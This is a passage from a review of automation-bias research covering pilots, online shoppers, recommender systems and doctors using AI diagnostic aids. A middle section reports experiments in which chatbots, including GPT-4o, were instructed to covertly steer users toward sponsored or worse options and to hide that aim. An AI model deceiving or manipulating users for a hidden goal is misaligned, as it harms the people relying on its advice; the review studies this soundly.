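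The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who were told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the study in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, noted that the training had not reduced omission errors. This is not very surprising, because a forewarned person can check a wrong instruction but has to watch everything all the time to notice an unannounced event.

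The evidence on accountability was mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Being careful may lead pilots both to check more and to feel more accountable, in which case an employer would gain little by telling them they will have to answer for their decisions.

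A later experiment with students had a more encouraging result. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may affect students more than professional pilots because pilots already answer for every flight. Researchers have since returned to accountability as a way to make people check automated advice.

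### Where attention goes

Skitka asked 70 students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engined aircraft. The aim was to find out whether people follow a computer's wrong instructions because they fail to check other information or because they check it and still defer to the computer. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they learned how often the computer and the gauges were right.

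On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students made similar choices about a car with a possible oil-pressure fault, and again showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people give other evidence proper weight once they have it, and that they follow wrong instructions because they fail to look at that evidence.

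That goes a little too far, because the students could see both readings and their reliability, and were not flying an aircraft at the same time. The experiment shows that people can weigh such evidence, but not that they will when they are busy. In the accountability experiment of 2000, Skitka and her colleagues attributed commission errors both to participants failing to take information into account and to their believing that the aid had better judgement.

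Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model explains both complacency and automation bias by how people direct their attention. A person with several things to do looks less often at whatever the automation appears to be handling, and so misses events it doesn't report. When the automation gives advice, the person may look up less of the other evidence, or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey cite experiments in which some people opened every display they needed to discover that an aid was wrong, but followed it anyway. A record of only where those people looked would have suggested that they had checked the aid's advice.

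In their model, the habit also reinforces itself, as it did for the route planner user who stopped checking, but a noticeable failure can restore some caution.

In the 80-student experiment, students with the aid tracked the circle no better than students without it, and found the tasks just as hard. If attention had simply moved from the automated task to other work, their tracking should have improved. They may have used the spare attention for nothing in particular, or the tracking score may have been too crude to show a small gain. The model is consistent with both improvement and no improvement, so this part of it is hard to test without measuring where people look and what they take in.

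Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The studies of pilots and crews support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since explaining the bias to students did reduce one kind of error. The comparison with unaided students also showed that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have noticed, even when it improves their overall score.

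The experiments could not establish how often this happens in real cockpits. The students' aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, far more often than an airline would tolerate. Real pilots see fewer failures, so they might check less than the students did. But they might also check more, because their own lives and their passengers' lives are at risk, while the students were earning course credit. Professional pilots in a simulator know the aircraft better than students do, but they also know that nobody will die and that researchers may have planned an emergency. To find the true rate, researchers would need to record how crews respond to wrong advice on ordinary flights, including the many on which a mistake causes no damage and nobody reports it.

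## From 2000: shoppers and product recommendations

Skitka's students could check the computer aid against gauges that were always right. Shoppers can't check a recommendation that way, because the right pair of headphones depends partly on what the buyer likes. Shoppers also have far more options than a pilot does, so an online shop's recommender has to narrow the options before showing them.

Suppose a shop sells 400 pairs of headphones. A filter for wireless models under £100 removes 340 of them. A ranking puts the other 60 in order, with 20 on the first page. A label marks one pair as "best", and a default adds a two-year warranty to the basket unless the shopper removes it. Shoppers can check the label by comparing that pair with others nearby, but they are less likely to catch the filter's mistakes because they never see the headphones it removed.

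Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two shopping aids in a simulated online shop. For the first, shoppers stated how much each product feature mattered to them and the minimum they would accept, and the aid produced a personal list of recommendations. People who used it searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. The second aid displayed selected products in a table that shoppers could sort by any feature. It also led people to consider fewer but better products, and improved their decisions on some measures.

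The minimums work like Simon's aspiration levels, except that a computer applies them to the whole catalogue instead of the first few products a shopper looks at. A tool like this might have found hotel D for the woman who booked hotel A. But the tool in the experiment built its list from the shopper's own stated preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people do when a recommendation is poor.

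### Why people buy the recommended product

Suppose a shop labels a kettle "best" and its weekly sales rise from 200 to 300. Some of the extra buyers may have bought the kettle they would have chosen after comparing them all. Others may have been saving effort, because another kettle would suit them slightly better but not by enough to justify ten minutes of reading. Others may have accepted the label without asking whether the kettle suited them. Sales records look the same in all three cases because they don't show whether buyers would endorse their choice on reflection. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) points out that research has mainly examined the benefits to firms, such as higher sales, although several mechanisms could produce those benefits.

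Comparing people who use recommendations with people who don't isn't a reliable way to measure the effect of recommendations, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In a study of algorithmic advice on complex financial products, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale found that the consumers they expected to respond most to the advice were less likely to want it.

When buyers are asked whether they like what they bought, the recommendation can influence their answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* describes music experiments with 169 students. The researchers gave songs random ratings of one to five stars and presented the ratings as predictions of how much each student would like the song. The ratings affected how much students would pay, even for songs they had just heard.

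An experiment can separate the three causes by moving the label to a worse product and then making the products easier to compare.

| Why people follow the label | The label moves to a worse kettle | The label moves and comparing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Good match | They ignore it | They ignore it |
| Saved effort | They follow it if the loss is small | They ignore it |
| Unexamined acceptance | They follow it | They follow it |

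### The worse charger

Sachin Banker and Salil Khetani published five experiments of this kind in 2019. In the first, 157 students shopped for a portable phone charger. They answered questions about their phone use and travel, watched a waiting screen while a system supposedly worked out its recommendations, and chose from six chargers in random order. The researchers had actually assigned the recommendations at random.

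Two of the six chargers were inferior copies of two others, identical in every listed respect except that each cost more or held less charge. In a later experiment with the same design, one charger cost $24.99 and its copy $30.99. Another could charge a phone four times, while its copy, at the same price, could do so only three and a half times. The researchers could therefore call the copy a worse choice without knowing the shopper's taste.

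The table shows the percentage of people who chose an inferior copy in the first three experiments.

| Product | Participants | No recommendation | Better option recommended | Inferior copy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chargers | 157 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 49% |
| Headphones | 143 | Not tested | 2.9% | 32% |
| Chargers, online | 533 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 45% |

In the first experiment, 4 of 44 people chose a copy when they received no recommendation, compared with 26 of 53 when the system recommended one. Good recommendations made almost no difference, because people rarely chose badly on their own with only six chargers to choose from. A recommender can help more in a shop with thousands of products, so these results don't show that recommenders harm shoppers overall.

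A good match can't explain why people chose the copies. Banker and Khetani tested whether saving effort could, by showing some of the 533 online participants nine features of each charger and others only price and capacity. People took 80 seconds to choose with nine features and 42 seconds with two, but a bad recommendation misled them about equally often. This is evidence against the effort explanation, but it isn't decisive because people who chose a copy lost only $6 or half a phone charge.

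The headphones experiment gives better evidence. All five pairs cost the same, and two randomly selected participants received the pair they had chosen. The inferior copy had lower expert ratings for sound quality and noise cancellation. About half the participants chose a pair before they saw any recommendation. Among those who were then recommended the copy, the share choosing the better pair fell from 77% to 60%. These people had already looked at all five pairs, so switching saved them little effort. They seem to have deferred to the system, which resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

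The people who followed the recommendation may have been reasonable to do so. If two pairs of headphones look the same apart from their ratings and a system recommends the lower-rated pair, a shopper might suspect that the other pair has a fault the ratings don't show. Banker and Khetani kept prices equal so that a higher price couldn't suggest higher quality, but the recommendation could still suggest it. People who chose the inferior headphones were less confident in their choice (69% against 84% for everyone else), as one would expect if they deferred because they were unsure.

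In another experiment, 120 students imagined a muscle injury that kept hurting. The system recommended both a physician for $50 and a physiotherapist for $120, and the researchers counted the physiotherapist as the worse choice. When they described the system as highly developed, 21% of students chose the physiotherapist, compared with 4% when they described it as a new tool in early testing. Students who had first practised on ten choices between treatments showed no such difference. But the statistical evidence that practice mattered was weak, and seeing a physiotherapist about a muscle injury is not clearly a mistake.

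Before shopping, half of the 200 online participants in the last experiment read an article about how often people believe fake news. On a suspicious-looking website, the article reduced the share who chose an inferior charger from 35% to 18%. It had no significant effect on an ordinary-looking website, which limits its usefulness because a shop that wants to mislead customers will try to look ordinary.

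### Ranking books at random

Shoppers may buy the products at the top of a list because they trust the ranking, or because a good ranking puts better products there. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated these explanations by promoting books at random. In their experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book.

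Some participants used an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books up among the top results without disclosing this. Others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models. It showed its suggestions in a row, with the sponsored books first. In three of the four chatbot groups, the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
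|---|---|---|
| Search, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuading, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, persuading and hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

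A high place in the search results had no significant effect. The margin of error runs from 18.3% to 26.5%, so a modest effect is possible. The hotel example, where the order of the list decided what a satisficer booked, would suggest a larger one. Regular readers may know what they like and search for it, while someone choosing a hotel in an unfamiliar town knows less about the options. So the result may not apply to products that people find hard to judge.

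The chatbot's words had a much larger effect. Its screen and the order of the books were the same with and without persuasion, so the additional 34 percentage points came from the conversation. Labels and an advance warning did not significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book. Telling the model to hide its intent made it less persuasive but also harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices, but not that they ended up with worse books. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. But in every group more than 60% had preferred the dollar from the start, so most people had little reason to care which book they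 chose. Unlike the inferior charger, a sponsored book also had no clearly better version to compare it with.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with better and worse answers. They reported it in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a preprint of a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in September 2026. Each of the 233 participants considered three situations, for a total of 699 observations. For some, the situations were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. For others, they were dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work.

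Each situation came with four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. In the shopping situations, that option met the buyer's stated needs and budget. The other three were a product that didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

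The adviser was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and it had a profile of the participant's personality. The researchers instructed a neutral version to serve the user. They gave a second version a hidden aim, written as a score: 100 points if the participant preferred one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

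| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
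| Called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

These figures come from the preprint's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral shopping adviser and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the one with a hidden aim, a difference of about 27 percentage points instead of 33.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the increase in the published version was up to 38 percentage points for shopping and 20 for personal problems, and a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports this as people choosing worse options five to eight times more often, but odds are not the same as frequency. In the preprint, people whose adviser had a hidden aim switched to a worse option about 2.2 times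 as often when shopping and 3.3 times as often with personal problems.

The psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches, so a company could steer people toward bad choices by giving an adviser the wrong goal, without any expertise in manipulation. But the tactics may have made the adviser seem more suspicious. In the shopping situations, 28.9% of participants mentioned a possible hidden motive unprompted when the adviser used tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim.

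Sabour and colleagues infer from the high helpfulness ratings that most people didn't notice the manipulation. The ratings don't prove this, because someone may find a conversation useful and still doubt the adviser's motives, and the researchers never asked about motives directly. Salvi and colleagues did ask, and only 22.3% of people who had talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, which supports the same conclusion.

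The experiment also made checking harder than it would be in a real shop. The products had no names or brands, so participants couldn't look up reviews or discover that a product didn't exist. But they had read the buyer's budget and all four descriptions, which was enough to rule out the product that was over budget. The choices were hypothetical, and people spending their own money might take more care.

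### Letting an assistant do the shopping

An experiment with real purchases gives some reason to doubt that shoppers check an AI assistant's suggestions. ProMarket, an economics website, reports that 265 people bought products on Amazon, and those who used conversational AI spent more without getting better products. Higher spending doesn't prove that they failed to check the suggestions, since they may have compared several products and still chosen an expensive one. To find out, researchers would have to record which alternatives people opened after they saw the assistant's pick.

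Unlike an assistant, a purchasing agent chooses the product itself, but it still has to read the shop's pages, with their rankings, labels and defaults. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading AI models a decision task originally designed for people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that the models responded much more strongly than people did to cues such as defaults, suggestions and highlighting. Someone who uses an agent to avoid being swayed by a shop's "best" label may therefore end up with the labelled product more often, and will find out only by checking which products the agent did not choose.

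## From 2004: doctors and computer diagnoses

Researchers who study doctors can often score each decision against a known right answer, and so estimate how much harm wrong advice does. For example, a biopsy can settle whether a breast X-ray showed cancer. A shopper, by contrast, may never find out whether another pair of headphones would have suited them better.

### Cancers without a mark

In breast screening, a film reader studies X-ray images called mammograms and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. By the early 2000s, software could scan the same images and mark suspicious areas. One such tool, R2 ImageChecker, had marked about 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation, but it also put an average of two marks on each case, many of them on harmless areas. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marks. The marks made no significant difference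 to how many cancers the readers recalled.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what readers did when the software missed a cancer. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, so they gave 20 of its readers 60 new cases, half of them cancers. These readers missed so many cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software's marks.

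| What the software did | Cases | Right decisions with marks | Right decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked a cancer in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked a cancer only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Left a cancer unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Marked a healthy case | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Left a healthy case unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Overall, the readers with marks recalled 52% of the cancers, and the readers without them recalled 68%.

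The study did not randomly assign readers to see the marks, and those who saw them recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including healthy women. They may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Even on cancers that the software marked correctly, they did nine percentage points worse, though this gap was not statistically significant. Subtracting those nine points still leaves a loss of 16 points on the unmarked cancers. A clear gap also remained, at 33% against 54%, after the researchers removed six cancers that were probably invisible on the films.

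The readers had some reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In the original trial, the software left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases, along with six to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

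Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the missing marks could have misled readers. Some may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly. Others may have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the makers had designed the tool to find features, not to judge them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a more recent experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Because the same people read under both conditions, differences between groups can't explain the fall. However, the experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI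 errors.

An average of no effect can hide this kind of harm. Alberdi's group reanalysed the British trial and found both help and harm, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

The rates of 6% to 11% given earlier for negative consultations come from five medical studies in a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. Rosbach and colleagues, who report this range, also cite a pooled estimate that wrong computer advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. They attribute the estimate to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. The increase is relative, so doctors who got 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with incorrect advice.

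Neither figure applies easily to other systems. The rate of negative consultations depends on how often the computer was wrong, and the five studies date from 1999 to 2006, before today's AI. Most also involved choices between a few options, with few images to interpret, and did not examine how experience or time pressure changed the result.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave much more alarming numbers. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

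| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the 60-point fall in accuracy among inexperienced readers includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

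Sánchez objects that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The error rate greatly affects the total harm. With 30% of suggestions wrong, an inexperienced reader gets about 18 more ratings in 100 wrong than with a perfect system. If only 2% were wrong and the reader's habits stayed the same, the increase would be about one rating in 100.

But as in the flight simulations, people may check the computer's advice differently than they would at work, since frequent errors could make them check more and the lack of real consequences could make them check less.

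A hospital also cannot assume that a system in daily use is rarely wrong. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

Some of the effect may have little to do with computers. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In the trust game described earlier, by contrast, only advice labelled as AI changed what people did.

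### Ten seconds per image

Doctors often work in a hurry, which should make checking harder. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in the pathology experiment described earlier, in which 28 experts judged the same images first without and then with an AI's estimates. For half the images in each round, they had ten seconds per image, with a countdown. The errors in the table are average distances from the true share, in percentage points.

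| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The experts reversed a correct judgment about 7% of the time both with and without the countdown, but ended up further from the truth when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe without making it more common. However, they did not test the difference in severity, and errors varied so much among the 19 reversals in each condition that it could easily be due to chance. With 280 estimates in each condition, the true reversal rates could also differ by around four percentage points.

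The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is better. A weight of 0.41 means that when the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the expert's final estimate was about four points higher, after adjusting for the estimate the expert had made alone. Under time pressure this rose to nearly five points. A separate measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from zero (ignoring the AI) to one (adopting its estimate), and that increase was statistically significant. The second measure wrongly counts a move away from the AI's estimate as partial reliance, but the weights don't have this flaw and also show more reliance under time pressure.

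Relying more on the AI was not necessarily a mistake. The countdown made the experts' unaided estimates worse, and their estimates with AI under the countdown were better than their unhurried estimates without it. A countdown also only partly reproduces the conditions of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and a pathologist can spend extra time on a difficult one.

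### Planted errors and a live assistant

Language models can produce a diagnosis along with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that tested whether training in AI protects doctors from such arguments when they are wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

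NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, and that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the difference between the groups.

The course evidently didn't make the physicians immune. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether the course helped. The trial's percentages for diagnostic accuracy also include partial credit. According to its registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none, so a physician could score 50% without ever choosing the best diagnosis.

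A study that planted no errors in the computer's advice found that the advice helped on balance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The right diagnosis was also listed first more often with the assistant (57.0% versus 47.8%), but this difference could be due to chance.

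The assistant also ran, hidden from the doctors, during the other 120 consultations, so Cusacovich and colleagues could measure how often doctors agreed with it by coincidence. The table shows the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

| The assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
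| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The 57% in the bottom right cell overstates how often doctors followed wrong suggestions, because doctors who never saw the suggestions made the same mistakes 40% of the time. Displaying a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by about 17 points, and this increase was not statistically significant.

Showing doctors a correct suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points. The doctors thus showed little sign of telling good suggestions from bad ones, and they benefited mainly because 62% of the suggestions were correct.

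Cusacovich and colleagues found the largest benefit, 44 percentage points, in the most difficult quarter of cases, while doctors did eight points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter. This pattern is plausible, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers measured difficulty by how often unaided doctors had failed, and each case had an average of only three unaided consultations. A case that three doctors happened to miss would count as difficult, and the next doctor would probably do better even without help.

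The comparison also favoured the assistant because doctors in both conditions had to work without reference books or websites. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

### How far experience protects

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did better than their juniors but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A new study of trainees found that experience protected much more strongly against wrong suggestions. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate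 was right and 45% when it was wrong. For senior residents who had completed a placement in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%.

The senior residents had an easier job than Dratsch's radiologists. They worked from written reports instead of interpreting images, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so someone who understood the reported findings could see that the estimates were absurd. The seniors' median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five, compared with three for the juniors. Experience seems to help most when the evidence plainly contradicts the advice, and less when the doctor has to judge an ambiguous image.

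The pathology experiment had a similar result, though the effect was modest. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 on their zero-to-one scale with each higher band. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more.

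Doctors who rely less on advice also gain less from it when it is good. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients from real admission records, first alone and then with a language model's list of ten possible diagnoses. Doctors who were not blood specialists improved significantly, while the specialists, who had done well from the start, did not. In the Spanish study, the doctors who did worst without the assistant also appeared to gain most from it, although the way the researchers measured ability probably exaggerates this too.

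When the model's list lacked the right diagnosis, the physicians' answers rarely improved. Yu and colleagues say the list misled them, but their analysis groups unchanged answers with worse ones. A list without the right diagnosis would be unlikely to improve anyone's answer, even if it misled nobody. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulated study with 223 health professionals, reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without AI advice.

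### Why the numbers differ

The experiments differ in ways that matter as much as the doctors' behaviour.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Answer before advice | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram marks, 2004 | Missed 20 of 30 cancers | No | Working film readers | Past cases |
| Simulated mammogram AI, 2023 | 12 of the last 40 | No | Inexperienced to very experienced | Test images |
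| Planted errors, 2025 | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Not required | Physicians trained in AI | Fictitious |
| Rare blood diseases, 2025 | About 30% of lists in an earlier test | Yes | Recently trained to consultant | Past records |
| Tumour cells, 2026 | Sizeable errors on about half the images | Yes, two weeks earlier | Mostly over 15 years' experience | Public image collections |
| Live assistant, 2026 | 98 of 260 | No | Median of six years' experience | Played by an AI |
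| Radiology residents, 2026 | About half | No | Trainees | Fictitious |

In every row, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a good system. The table also helps explain why the 7% rate in pathology and the 60-point fall in mammography are closer than they look. The 7% is a share of all estimates. If the mammography fall is also spread over all 40 test mammograms, it comes to the 18 in 100 calculated above for inexperienced radiologists and 11 in 100 for very experienced ones. Both figures are still higher than 7%, but they count the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice.

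The pathologists were mostly veterans and had already given their own answers, which may explain some of the remaining gap. But no two of these experiments differ only in whether doctors answered first, so the table can't show how much answering first helps. Research on making people check includes tests that vary this directly, as well as tests of different ways to explain an AI's advice to radiologists.

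### Real patients

Researchers can't ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so most estimates of automation bias in medicine come from simulations and past cases. Trials in routine practice measure whether patients do better overall when doctors have AI.

The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. If the AI-supported readers had been missing many cancers because the AI failed to flag them, more women in that group should have developed symptoms before their next screening.

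This is consistent with the eye-tracking experiment. Readers may well overlook cancers that an AI misses, but if the AI misses few and finds many that people would have missed, women are still better off. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

In a trial with 685 patients, AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The evidence for the loss of skill mentioned earlier comes from records at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods.

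The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared reports for specialists before appointments. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which specialists had received a report, and did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result suggests that wholesale copying was rare, but the notes would also look alike if the reports mostly contained what the specialists would have written anyway.

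## From 2015: evidence that people also distrust algorithms

Research on pilots and doctors mostly measured how often people follow a computer that is wrong. Psychologists who study forecasting worried instead that many people still wouldn't use statistical formulas, which had been beating human forecasters since Paul Meehl's comparisons in the 1950s. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people avoid formulas because they lose confidence in them faster than in a person when both make the same mistake. For example, a driver whose own choice of route adds 20 minutes to a trip dismisses the mistake, but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

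They tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

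People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although betting on it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant, and when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a person's. The model had the smaller average error for 83% of them, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

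Some participants may not have noticed that the model was more accurate. In the first experiment, the model missed by an average of 23 percentile points and people missed by 27, and participants saw the results one at a time. The gap was easier to see in the airline task, and the aversion was weaker there. In the larger of the two airline experiments, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

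The loss of confidence in the model also partly corrected expectations that had been too high. The table shows how many of the 50 states people in that experiment expected each forecaster to rank exactly right.

| Forecaster | Expected by people who had seen neither perform | Expected by people who had seen both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| The participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

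On this measure, experience halved people's expectations of both the model and themselves. Their general confidence ratings, on a scale from one to five, do fit the explanation that Dietvorst and colleagues gave. Confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.36, while people's confidence in themselves barely changed (2.92 to 2.90).

### The same advice under two labels

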